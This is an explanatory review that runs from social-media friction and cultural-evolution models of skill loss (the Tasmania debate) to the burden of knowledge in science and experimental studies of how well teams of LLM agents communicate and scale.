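Social media companies have mostly tried to make sharing effortless. The Santa Fe Institute's *Friction and the Case Against Efficiency in Social Media* (2024), the outline for a working group, argues for putting some obstacles back. The organisers suggest that friction can filter what people share and make them think more about it.

In 2020, Twitter began asking some users whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it, and reported that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt. The same year, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and reported that the number of such messages fell by 70 per cent. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure clicks and messages, not whether people believed fewer false things.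 WhatsApp's limit also applied to true and false messages alike.

Friction that treats every story equally can still change the mix of true and false stories people see. Suppose a prompt makes everyone in the earlier retweet example 20 per cent less likely to share anything. Each person who shares a true story then prompts 0.4 others to share it instead of 0.5, and the expected cascade shrinks from 2 people to 1.7. For a false story, the number prompted falls from 0.85 to 0.68 and the cascade from 6.7 people to 3.1. The false story loses more than half its audience and the true one loses a sixth, because the cut at each step compounds over a longer chain. This friction most reduces whatever spreads most easily, so it would equally limit an urgent, true warning that spread as easily as the false story.

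If everybody waits an hour before sharing a story but is just as likely to share it in the end, the story reaches the same number of people. The delay helps only if someone uses the hour to check the story or if some people lose interest.

### When friction helps

Communication friction among people looking for an answer does more good than harm only when the problem is hard, there is time to search, and the first answers are poor enough that everyone copying them would matter. A problem is hard here if small improvements lead to dead ends. The table shows how this rule applies to people who share finished answers.

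| Problem | Time available | First answers | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Any | Any | Share everything at once |
| Hard | Short | Any | Share everything and use the best answer so far |
| Hard | Long | Close to the best possible | Share everything |
| Hard | Long | Mediocre | Work apart, then compare answers at intervals |

If the difficulty comes from misleading tests, as in Zollman's example, the group should share all its results and assign someone to keep testing the unpopular option. If people are working on the answer together, they should stay in contact, because they gain more from combining their abilities than they lose by agreeing early.

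Groups often don't know in advance which row applies to them. Rosenstock and colleagues think this makes it impractical to choose a network from these models, because the group would need to know how much better one option is than another, which is what it is trying to find out. But a group can look at its members' first answers before sharing them. If people who worked separately arrive at very different answers of similar quality, the problem probably has many peaks, and they should work separately for longer. If the answers agree, the group has less to gain from waiting, unless everyone started from the same mistaken source.

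## Knowledge that builds up over generations, and the rising cost of learning it

A group keeps a skill such as canoe building only if someone younger learns it before everyone who has it dies. The skill may fade over the generations if learners usually end up a little worse than their teachers. But if a few end up better and others copy them, people can eventually make things that nobody could have invented alone.

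### Innovation in a collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain in which each person is a neuron. They argue that inventions come from luck, small improvements and combining previously separate ideas, and don't depend on lone geniuses, just as no neuron has a thought by itself. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan sold theirs. Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had read the same books by Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers, and both had travelled among islands.

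Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on examples, because they know of no systematic study of where inventions come from. Their claims about the rate of innovation are easier to test. They think it depends on how many people there are and how well connected they are, on transmission fidelity (the share of a skill or idea that survives being passed from one person to another), and on how much learners differ from one another. They cite research showing that larger cities produce more patents per person, though this may be partly because inventive people move to large cities. They accept that too much contact can make everyone think alike, but argue that real societies are so sparsely connected that more contact would still help.

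### How a small population loses a skill

The account builds on a model that *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) sets out in full. Suppose N people learn to make fishing nets, and a number measures each person's skill.

1. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the best net-maker of the old one.
2. Copying is imperfect. The most likely result is a skill that falls short of the best net-maker's by an amount L, for loss.
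3. Learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on S, for spread. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the high side, so most learners do worse than the person they copied and a lucky few do better.
4. The more learners there are, the better the luckiest is likely to be. On average, the best of N learners differs from the old best by −L + S × (0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.
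5. The next generation copies that person, so this is also the average change in skill from one generation to the next.

Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than e^(L/S − 0.577). The table gives this threshold for S = 1, along with the change in skill per generation in a large and a small population.

| Loss in copying (L) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
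|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | +4.9 | +3.3 |
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 10 | about 12,400 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

If the population falls from 4,000 learners to 800, people keep improving at the easy skills in the first two rows but start to lose the one in the third. In this model, accurate copying matters far more than the number of learners. Halving the loss from 8 to 4 cuts the number of learners needed to maintain a skill from 1,674 to 31, whereas doubling the number of learners raises the change per generation by only 0.7. Differences between learners help, because all improvement comes from the best mistakes, but only if people can tell who is best.

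### The dispute over Tasmania

Isolation reduced scientists' output during the First World War, and Henrich proposes that over thousands of years it can cause a population to lose skills entirely. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

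The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians lost some of their tools. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and about 500 years later bone tools disappeared. Stone tools became finer over the same period, as the model predicts for an easier skill. Henrich estimates that the island had about 4,000 people at the time of European contact, of whom about 800 would have been potential learners of any one craft. The people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate, kept their bows, nets and barbed spears. Their population was at least twice as large, and they had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

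In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the history and the model. They write that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians made seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. A shrinking population could also make up for losing its best teachers by practising more. Children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where people copied only a parent, or whatever was most common, skill did not depend on population size.

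In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best maker a share p of the time and a parent otherwise, skill changes p times as fast, but the population needed to avoid losses stays the same. Population size stops mattering only when p is zero. Fieldwork suggests that p is above zero. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn first from their parents and later from great hunters.

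The equation behind this reply assumes that learners who copy a parent lose no skill on average. If they lose as much as those who copy the best maker, and only a fifth of learners copy the best, the population might have to be up to five times as large. That weakens the reply but doesn't defeat it. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had already found that Henrich's model largely survives changes to its assumptions. The archaeological objection is stronger. Henrich and colleagues left the discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper, arguing that little in the theory depends on one case.

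### Tests on islands and in laboratories

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact and found that larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. They counted each group's tools and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the example of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counts as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which counts as 16. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had 275,000 people.

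Ten groups is a small sample, and Vaesen and colleagues offer another explanation. Larger societies have more specialists, who can master harder crafts because each learns fewer of them. This would produce the same pattern even if population size had no effect on how well people copy.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival cause. Only two supported population size, Kline and Boyd's and a study of farming and herding peoples. In the version of the second study reported in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), population size accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the number of tool parts among 40 groups, and the risk of food running out explained no further variation. Risk is the better predictor among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024).

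Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies of hunter-gatherers measured the wrong population. Their model depends on how many people share information, and a small band that often meets its neighbours shares information with many people outside the band. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until somebody measures the contact between bands. The Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik Inuit of Greenland remain a problem for the theory, because both made complex tools although only a few hundred people interacted in each group.

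The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) reports that in laboratory experiments, chains of people who pass on designs for things such as baskets and hand-axes improve them more when they can use teaching or language, and that larger or partly connected groups also do better. But in the experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants who learned from one earlier maker of paper planes improved the planes over the generations, while those who learned from two or four did not, even though the larger groups had better planes available to copy. The researchers suggest that comparing several designs overloaded people's working memory.

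### When learning takes up a whole life

The biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland argued in 2012 that faithful transmission is the key to the build-up of culture. A simple calculation shows why it can matter so much. Suppose that in each generation a society invents ten things from scratch, plus one more for every 20 it already knows, by improving or combining them. If it also forgets 10 per cent of what it knows, its stock of knowledge levels off at 200 items, where it gains 20 and loses 20 per generation. If it forgets 6 per cent, the stock levels off at 1,000. If it forgets 4 per cent, the new things it derives from old knowledge outnumber the things it forgets, and the stock grows for ever.

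The simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also has a fidelity threshold. When the simulated creatures already learned widely from one another, they accumulated culture under a wide range of conditions only if fidelity was above 0.85. When most of them started out learning by themselves, the threshold was close to 1. The modellers warn that both figures may be too high because their assumptions were unfavourable to learning from others.

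In the calculation about inventions, people learn and invent equally well whether they know ten things or 10,000. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) instead assumes that learning takes more effort as knowledge accumulates. Suppose people have 40 years to learn and work, and must learn everything already known before adding anything. Each existing result takes a tenth of a year to learn, and a generation adds one new result for every year its members have left.

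Suppose each generation has 40 years and must learn all earlier results, at ten a year, before adding its own at one a year. The first generation has nothing to learn and adds 40 results. The second spends four years learning them and adds 36. After ten generations there are about 260 results, and the total never passes 400, because learning 400 results takes all 40 years. With twice as many researchers, a generation might add two results a year, and the total would approach 400 sooner but still not pass it. To raise that limit, people must learn faster, live longer or divide the knowledge between them.

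Other models avoid the plateau by assuming that people learn faster when there is more left to learn. According to *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, these models make learning speed proportional to the amount of available knowledge a person lacks. Learning 90 per cent of ten results then takes as long as learning 90 per cent of ten million. This may hold for someone picking up words in a foreign city, but hardly for someone reading through a library at a fixed number of pages an hour.

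### The burden of knowledge in modern science

Scientists have divided up the growing body of knowledge by specialising. Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) that as knowledge accumulates, inventors must study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and that both reduce what one person can do. If researchers retire at 65 and start producing new work at 30 instead of 25, they lose an eighth of their productive years. If each learns only half a field, a project that needs the whole field takes two people, who must also spend time explaining their halves to each other.

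Jones derived six predictions from a model of this burden and tested them on data about individual inventors. The data were consistent with all six. The model can also explain why doctorates have become longer and why academics collaborate more. Both trends could have other causes, such as competition for jobs, so they are weaker evidence for the model than the tests on inventors.

The burden of learning does not have to grow as fast as knowledge. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that people simplify what they teach, and that some learning makes later learning easier, as discrete mathematics does for programming. A good theory can also replace many separate facts. The online essay *Against the burden of knowledge* objects instead that research may be getting less effective because new ideas face growing barriers to becoming products, or because scientific institutions waste money.

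*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), provides evidence that research is getting harder. This is Charles Jones, a different economist. They define research productivity as the growth rate that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers, and they found it falling everywhere they looked. Keeping up the steady doubling of computer chip density, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, they calculate that research productivity halves every 13 years (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). To keep income per person growing at a constant rate, the country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years, a 16-fold increase over 52 years.

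The main criticism concerns how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity, which is by comparing the number of researchers with percentage growth. *Should-Read*, a blog note from the American think tank Equitable Growth, questions that benchmark. Suppose engineers once doubled the components on a chip from 1,000 to 2,000, and later doubled them from one million to two million with 18 times as many people. By this measure, productivity has fallen to an eighteenth. But the later team added 1,000 times as many components, or about 56 times as many per researcher. Percentage growth is the right measure for forecasting whether steady exponential growth can continue, though a fall in productivity measured this way doesn't establish that researchers have become worse at finding ideas.

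The essay *Draft for comment* argues that the finding doesn't imply stagnation either, since growth can continue as long as research effort rises fast enough. The finding also doesn't show why research productivity fell. Having more to learn before reaching the frontier would lower it, and so would a shortage of easy discoveries, which economists call the fishing-out effect and represent with an exponent in their growth equations.

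### Old papers in large fields

More researchers also produce more for everyone to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers each year, the most-cited papers tend to stay the same. New papers in these fields are less likely to disrupt existing work. They rarely become highly cited, and those that do seldom get there by slowly gathering attention. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers compare each new paper with work they already know instead of judging it on its merits, so authors find it hard to get published, read or cited unless they refer to well-known papers.

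A simple calculation makes the mechanism plausible. Suppose each scientist writes one paper a year and reads 250 new ones, chosen at random. In a field of 1,000 people, a new paper has about 250 readers, a quarter of the field, and two colleagues will have read about 62 of the same new papers. In a field of 100,000, a new paper still has about 250 readers, but that is only 0.25 per cent of the field. Two colleagues will more often than not have no new paper in common, so any paper they have both read is probably a classic.

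However, fields grow as they age, and age alone might explain the pattern. A young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then attract more people because of it, in which case a stable set of leading papers would reflect success rather than congestion. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that they cannot rule this out.

A post on the blog Information Processing, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the hypothesis very plausible but points out two exceptions, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and deep learning, which both spread rapidly. Small laboratories could check that these worked without first needing the whole field's approval. New theories are harder to check and gain acceptance less easily. If this is right, how much a field's size slows its progress depends on how easily people can check new information.

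### More combinations than anyone can test

*Recombinant growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats existing knowledge as the raw material for new ideas, whereas the work of Jones and of Chu and Evans treats it as an obstacle to them. Researchers combine old ideas into new ones, as plant breeders cross existing varieties, and each success can be combined again. The supply of possible ideas therefore grows faster than anyone can use it, and the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth.

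Suppose a research station has 1,000 plant varieties, which make 499,500 possible pairs, and can test 10,000 pairs a year. Testing them all would take about 50 years. A hundred more varieties would add 104,950 pairs, or more than ten years' work, without increasing the number the station can test each year. The new varieties help only if they are better than the old ones or if breeders can predict which crosses are worth trying. The number of combinations grows even faster when each has more than two ingredients. Twenty steps can be ordered in so many ways that someone trying one order every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them.

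Good ideas can get harder to find even when there are more possible ideas than anyone can test and researchers are as good as ever. Charles Jones combines Weitzman's approach with earlier work by the economist Samuel Kortum, treating each idea as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw. If the draws follow an exponential distribution, each extra unit of productivity is rarer by the same factor. The best of 1,000 recipes then has an average productivity of 7.5, the best of 2,000 about 8.2, and the best of a million 14.4. Raising the best from 7.5 by 0.7 takes another 1,000 tests, but raising it from 14.4 by the same amount takes another million. The best productivity grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes tested, just as the best of N learners improves with ln N in Henrich's model.

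### Which limits are human?

Mesoudi's plateau depends on people dying and their successors starting from nothing. Researchers who never died would learn each result only once, so the amount already known would not hold them back, but the rate of new results still could. Suppose again that everyone must learn every result, that learning one takes a tenth of a year, and that each researcher produces one result per year of research. If r results appear each year, learning them takes up r/10 of everyone's time. A network of n researchers therefore produces r = n × (1 − r/10) results a year, so r = n / (1 + n/10). Ten researchers produce 5 results a year, 100 produce 9.1 and 1,000 produce 9.9, and the total stays below ten however many join.

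This speed limit applies to any learner, human or not, that needs time to absorb others' findings. Reading ten times as fast raises the limit tenfold. Specialisation also raises it, to the extent that a researcher can safely ignore the rest of the network's results.

Copying losses mostly affect people, because they have to work out a skill from what they see others do. A computer program can copy its own files exactly. In Henrich's model, exact copying makes both the loss and the spread zero, so a single copy is enough to preserve a skill, but the skill never improves. To improve, a learner needs a source of variation and a reliable way to recognise improvements.

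The congestion that Chu and Evans describe also depends partly on human limits and incentives. Authors who didn't need to publish for their careers would have less reason to cite the classics. Faster readers would cover more of the literature, but if they also wrote faster by the same factor, the share of new papers each could read would not rise.

A researcher who lived longer or paid closer attention would face the same arithmetic in searching for better recipes. A more able one might choose better recipes to test, or run the tests faster where the test allows it. But plant breeders who could think a thousand times faster about which varieties to cross would still have to wait for the seeds to grow.

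## What teams and large populations of AI agents gain and lose by communicating

Death, slow study and imperfect copying limit how much knowledge people can build up. They matter much less to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Agents have three abilities that people lack:

- They can copy themselves. A copy starts with everything the original learned in training, so it doesn't need years of study, and no skill dies with its holder.
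- They can share weights, the numbers inside a model that store what it has learned. If developers train one copy further, the others can load the new weights and gain the same skill.
- They can exchange long messages at once. An agent can send another the full record of its work, evidence included, and the other can read it in seconds.

Some friction remains because an agent can read only a limited amount, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and some work has to wait for other work. The experiments on teams test what agents gain by sending one another messages, not by sharing weights, so whatever an agent learned during a task reached the others only if the agent wrote it down.

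Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* that if messages can be any length, a team can reproduce whatever a single agent does by passing on the whole record at each handover. Real teams pass on summaries instead. A summary removes clutter that might distract the next agent, but it can also leave out something that agent needs. In 18 comparisons on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), short summaries helped when they kept nearly everything that mattered, especially with weaker models. When they lost useful information, the gain shrank or became a loss, especially with stronger models, which can find what they need in a cluttered record.

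### Where teams help and where they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tests a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and about the same limit on total reasoning, so each team member could do less reasoning than a single agent.

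| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not at all | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Not at all; a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Each reports to a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
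| Hybrid | They report to a coordinator and also message one another | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error factor estimates, from the agents' records, how much extra work their errors cause. It has attracted attention because it suggests that independent agents make 17 times as many errors as single agents, but they failed only 1.2 times as many tasks (63 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent). The error factor did not predict performance once the researchers held other features of the teams constant.

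Communication changed which errors agents made. In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, single agents left out a fact they had already established. Centralised teams did so in 8.3 per cent, because the coordinator combined the agents' findings. But teams made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading a message or doing conflicting work. These occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communicating.

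The effect of using teams varied widely between tasks, although the average relative gain across all the benchmarks and team types was −0.3 per cent. On questions for financial analysts, centralised teams scored 63.1 per cent and single agents 34.9, a relative gain of 81 per cent. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied the business. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8 per cent, centralised teams 28.2 and independent teams 17.0. Making an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, such as looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. Teams gave these steps to different agents and used their budget on messages about them.

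### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues also propose the rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They derived it by fitting one equation to all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236z, where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when z is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45 per cent. In 15 of 16 cases on two benchmarks of software and computer tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent.

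The estimate of the threshold is very imprecise. The margin of error on the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, z could be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.66. The 0.236 is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. One related result remains significant after this correction, but it shows only that teams score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher.

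Luck could also produce a pattern like this one. Suppose teams and single agents have the same true success rate of 45 per cent on every set of tasks, and each attempts 20 tasks, as in the test on 16 cases. Chance will often move a score by ten points. The team will look about ten points worse where the single agent happens to score 55 per cent, and about ten points better where it scores 35. The team's apparent gain therefore falls as the single agent's score rises, reaching zero at 45 per cent, even though teams make no difference. Real tasks vary in difficulty by more than this, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

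Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, avoided the problem by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain. They tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. In their teams, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 cases that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. With no limit on its use of tokens (words or parts of words), the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

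This is good evidence against applying the rule everywhere, but weaker evidence against teams. The agent in charge never saw the descriptions of the tools it was asking its colleague to use. When it ordered a change to the database, the colleague carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. In the case that ended in a tie, the team led by ten points when a different model played the customer. Yang and Shi also had too wide a margin of error to tell whether the gain from a team falls as models get better.

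Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, raises three objections to any threshold of this kind. Scores cannot go above 100 per cent, so gains shrink near the top whatever the agents do. High and low single-agent scores tend to come from different benchmarks and models, which may differ in other ways. Finally, a team may do well on hard tasks because it used more computing power, not because its members communicated.

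*PACE* also re-examines 235 comparisons from four studies. In Kim and colleagues' comparisons, teams gained 5.6 points where the single agent scored below 45 per cent and lost 13.9 points where it scored higher. In two of the other studies, teams did slightly worse both below and above 45 per cent, by 1.4 points at most. In the fourth, teams did better by 11.2 points below 45 per cent and by 3.4 points above it. The relationship between the single agent's score and the team's gain did not change detectably at 45 per cent, but the analysis was exploratory and only 18 of the comparisons come from Kim and colleagues' own data. A team probably has less to add where one agent already does well, but there is little reason to think that the benefit ends at the same percentage on every task.

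### Communication or just more attempts?

A team also gets more attempts at a problem than one agent answering once. Suppose five agents debate for three rounds. They write 15 answers, and in each of the last two rounds each agent also reads the other four agents' previous answers, for a total of 40 readings. If a question and an answer are equally long, reading an answer uses half as many tokens as a complete attempt. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 35 separate attempts, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 35 answers from agents that never communicate.

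*PACE* applies this principle to nine published studies. Teams beat a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but lost their lead in 53 of these when compared with several separate attempts. In a study by Choi and colleagues, for example, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent. Across all comparisons with several attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams sceptically, so this average does not show how often communication helps in general.

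These results concern what copies of a model gain by reading each other's answers. They are not evidence against using many copies, because the voting agents are also copies of one model. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, five debating agents unanimously gave a wrong answer to 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five agents that answered separately. Like the Zurich students who saw one another's guesses, the debating agents came to agree without a matching gain in accuracy.

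According to *PACE*, communication could still help when agents have different evidence, have a tool that checks answers, or are different models that make different mistakes.

### How much thirty copies know

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measure how much each extra agent adds using the effective number of independent members. The effect is named after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope each exerted less force as the group grew. The usual formula for the effective number, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), uses the same correlation ρ for every group size N. Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation change with team size, as ρ = cN^(−β), so the effective number becomes N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

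The value of c reflects how much the agents' answers overlap, and β how fast the overlap shrinks as the team grows.

- If β is 0, the overlap never shrinks, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but ever more slowly, in proportion to N^β for large teams.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective number eventually grows in proportion to the team.

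In one example, copies of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, worked on arithmetic word problems. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. For agents that saw one another's answers, the best fit was c = 0.57 with β close to 0. For agents that saw something else, β was about 0.25 and c was between 0.33 and 0.43, depending on what they saw. The table uses c = 0.33 for these agents.

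| Agents | Effective number when agents see each other's answers | Effective number when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 8.8 |

The experiments stopped at 30 agents, so the last row is an extrapolation. Debating teams of ten are already close to their ceiling of 1.75, and adding 90 more agents raises the figure by only about 0.1. Parameters fitted to teams of up to five predicted the results for larger teams with an average error of 12 per cent or less, so a small trial can show whether a bigger team is worth paying for.

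However, this version of the effective number measures how varied the answers are, so two different wrong answers count as variety. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how often agents were right or wrong together, all the arrangements had a ceiling on these problems. On multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost perfectly before they communicated (a correlation of about 0.97), so they had hardly any variety to lose.

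Agents that debated improved, with changes from wrong to right answers exceeding changes from right to wrong by about eight points. But agents that only reread their own earlier answers, or that saw answers to unrelated questions, improved about as much. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from thinking again, which an agent can do alone.

Only mixing different model families lowered c and raised the ceiling. But making different mistakes is not enough to make a team more accurate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models, their errors became less alike, but a vote among them was only 0.3 points more accurate. A weaker model can add as many errors as it corrects.

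### Information never sent and information not used

Agents that have different evidence have more to tell each other, but they can still fail in several ways. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes these failures. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent. They learn nothing if they exchange only these probabilities, but they can tell whether the connectors match if they exchange the types.

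In that example, information is lost because of the form of the message, however accurate the agents are. Chu and Shen tested a longer version with several product features on 60 cases. When agents reported probabilities, even the best way of combining those probabilities got 44 cases right. When they passed on the features themselves, the final agent got all 60 right.

Agents can also fail to send the relevant facts. In another task, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry they needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, a table holder that did not know the question could send only part of the table, and the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent asked first, the answer was right in all 100. In theory, finding one entry in a table of 1,024 takes 10 bits for the question and 1 for the reply, while sending the whole table takes 1,024 bits. But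 Gemma, a model from Google, left the question out of its message in 32 of 50 cases, and its teams did no better when they could ask.

Agents can also receive everything they need and still get the answer wrong. Chu and Shen compressed an entire table of 1,024 entries into a 256-token message. The receiving agent answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it had eight times as much room to reason. Sending more information therefore shifted some of the work from communicating to reading.

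An experiment in *PACE* shows how badly a team can do when its members don't share what they know. Five agents had to choose between four candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong candidate, while the facts that only some of them had favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time, but the debating team did so only 18.2 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. The model could use the evidence when it had all of it, so the loss came mainly from the exchange between agents. Larger models may share more, but a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model also failed this test completely in a smaller trial.

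When a channel is narrow, agents also have to decide who should say what. Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, studied pairs of image classifiers that each saw part of a handwritten digit and could send only a few bits to a receiver. With two bits, each can send one of four messages. If both sort the ten digits into the same four groups, the receiver can tell at most four digits apart. If their groups cross, like the rows and columns of a grid, there are 16 combinations, enough for all ten digits. Designing the messages together raised accuracy by 18 to 23 points. A simple agreement that one classifier would report the row and the other the column gave about half of that gain.

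But a pair with good messages can still do worse than one classifier that uses all the bits itself. To do better, the partner has to contribute evidence the other lacks. With six bits and images cut into top and bottom halves, pairs made about half as many errors as the best single classifier. With encyclopedia abstracts cut in half, they never gained more than 0.6 points. Salahshour also proves that two classifiers' individual accuracy cannot show whether they would make a good pair, so developers have to test them together.

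### Work that has to be done in sequence

Even if agents communicated perfectly, a team could not do everything at once. Suppose a job takes one agent one day, and a share s of the work must be done in sequence. If n agents split the rest evenly, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n days, so the team is 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one agent. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors. If s is 0.1, 100 agents are about 9.2 times as fast as one, and no team, however large, can be more than ten times as fast.

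Amdahl's law is the same function as the effective number. Dividing the top and bottom of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) by N gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of s. A group of 100 whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to 9.2 independent members, just as 100 agents with a tenth of their work in sequence are 9.2 times as fast as one. Adding members reduces the independent part of the error, or the time spent on work that can be divided, but not the error that members share or the time spent on work that they cannot divide.

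*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law with teams of one to five agents on coding jobs of 20 tasks each. The jobs varied in how much of the work could be done in parallel: 90, 50 or 20 per cent. For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times respectively. As the law predicts, teams gained most when more of the work was parallel and almost nothing when little of it was. Even with 90 per cent of the work in parallel, their speed-up usually fell short of the limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to it.

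Amdahl's law leaves out the time that agents spend coordinating. Suppose that in the one-day job, each agent adds 0.001 days of messages for the team to handle. Ten agents then finish 5 times as fast as one, and 30 agents finish 6.3 times as fast. But 100 agents finish only 4.8 times as fast, because handling their messages takes as long as all the work that must be done in sequence. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team about tripled the turns.

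Accuracy can similarly peak and then fall as a team grows. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of one model discuss questions in turn. On abstract algebra, teams of two got 61 per cent right, teams of four 73 per cent and teams of eight 65 per cent. The researchers padded the conversations to the same length, so longer conversations alone do not explain the fall. But the test had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51.

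The law also assumes that the job stays the same size, but a larger team can take on more work. Suppose every job starts with one hour of work that can't be split among agents, and each of 100 agents then follows a separate lead for nine hours. The team finishes in ten hours, while one agent would need 901, so the speed-up is about 90. This is why agents gain most on searches with many independent leads, such as the financial questions, and much less when each step has to wait for the result of the one before.

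### A social network with more than a million agents

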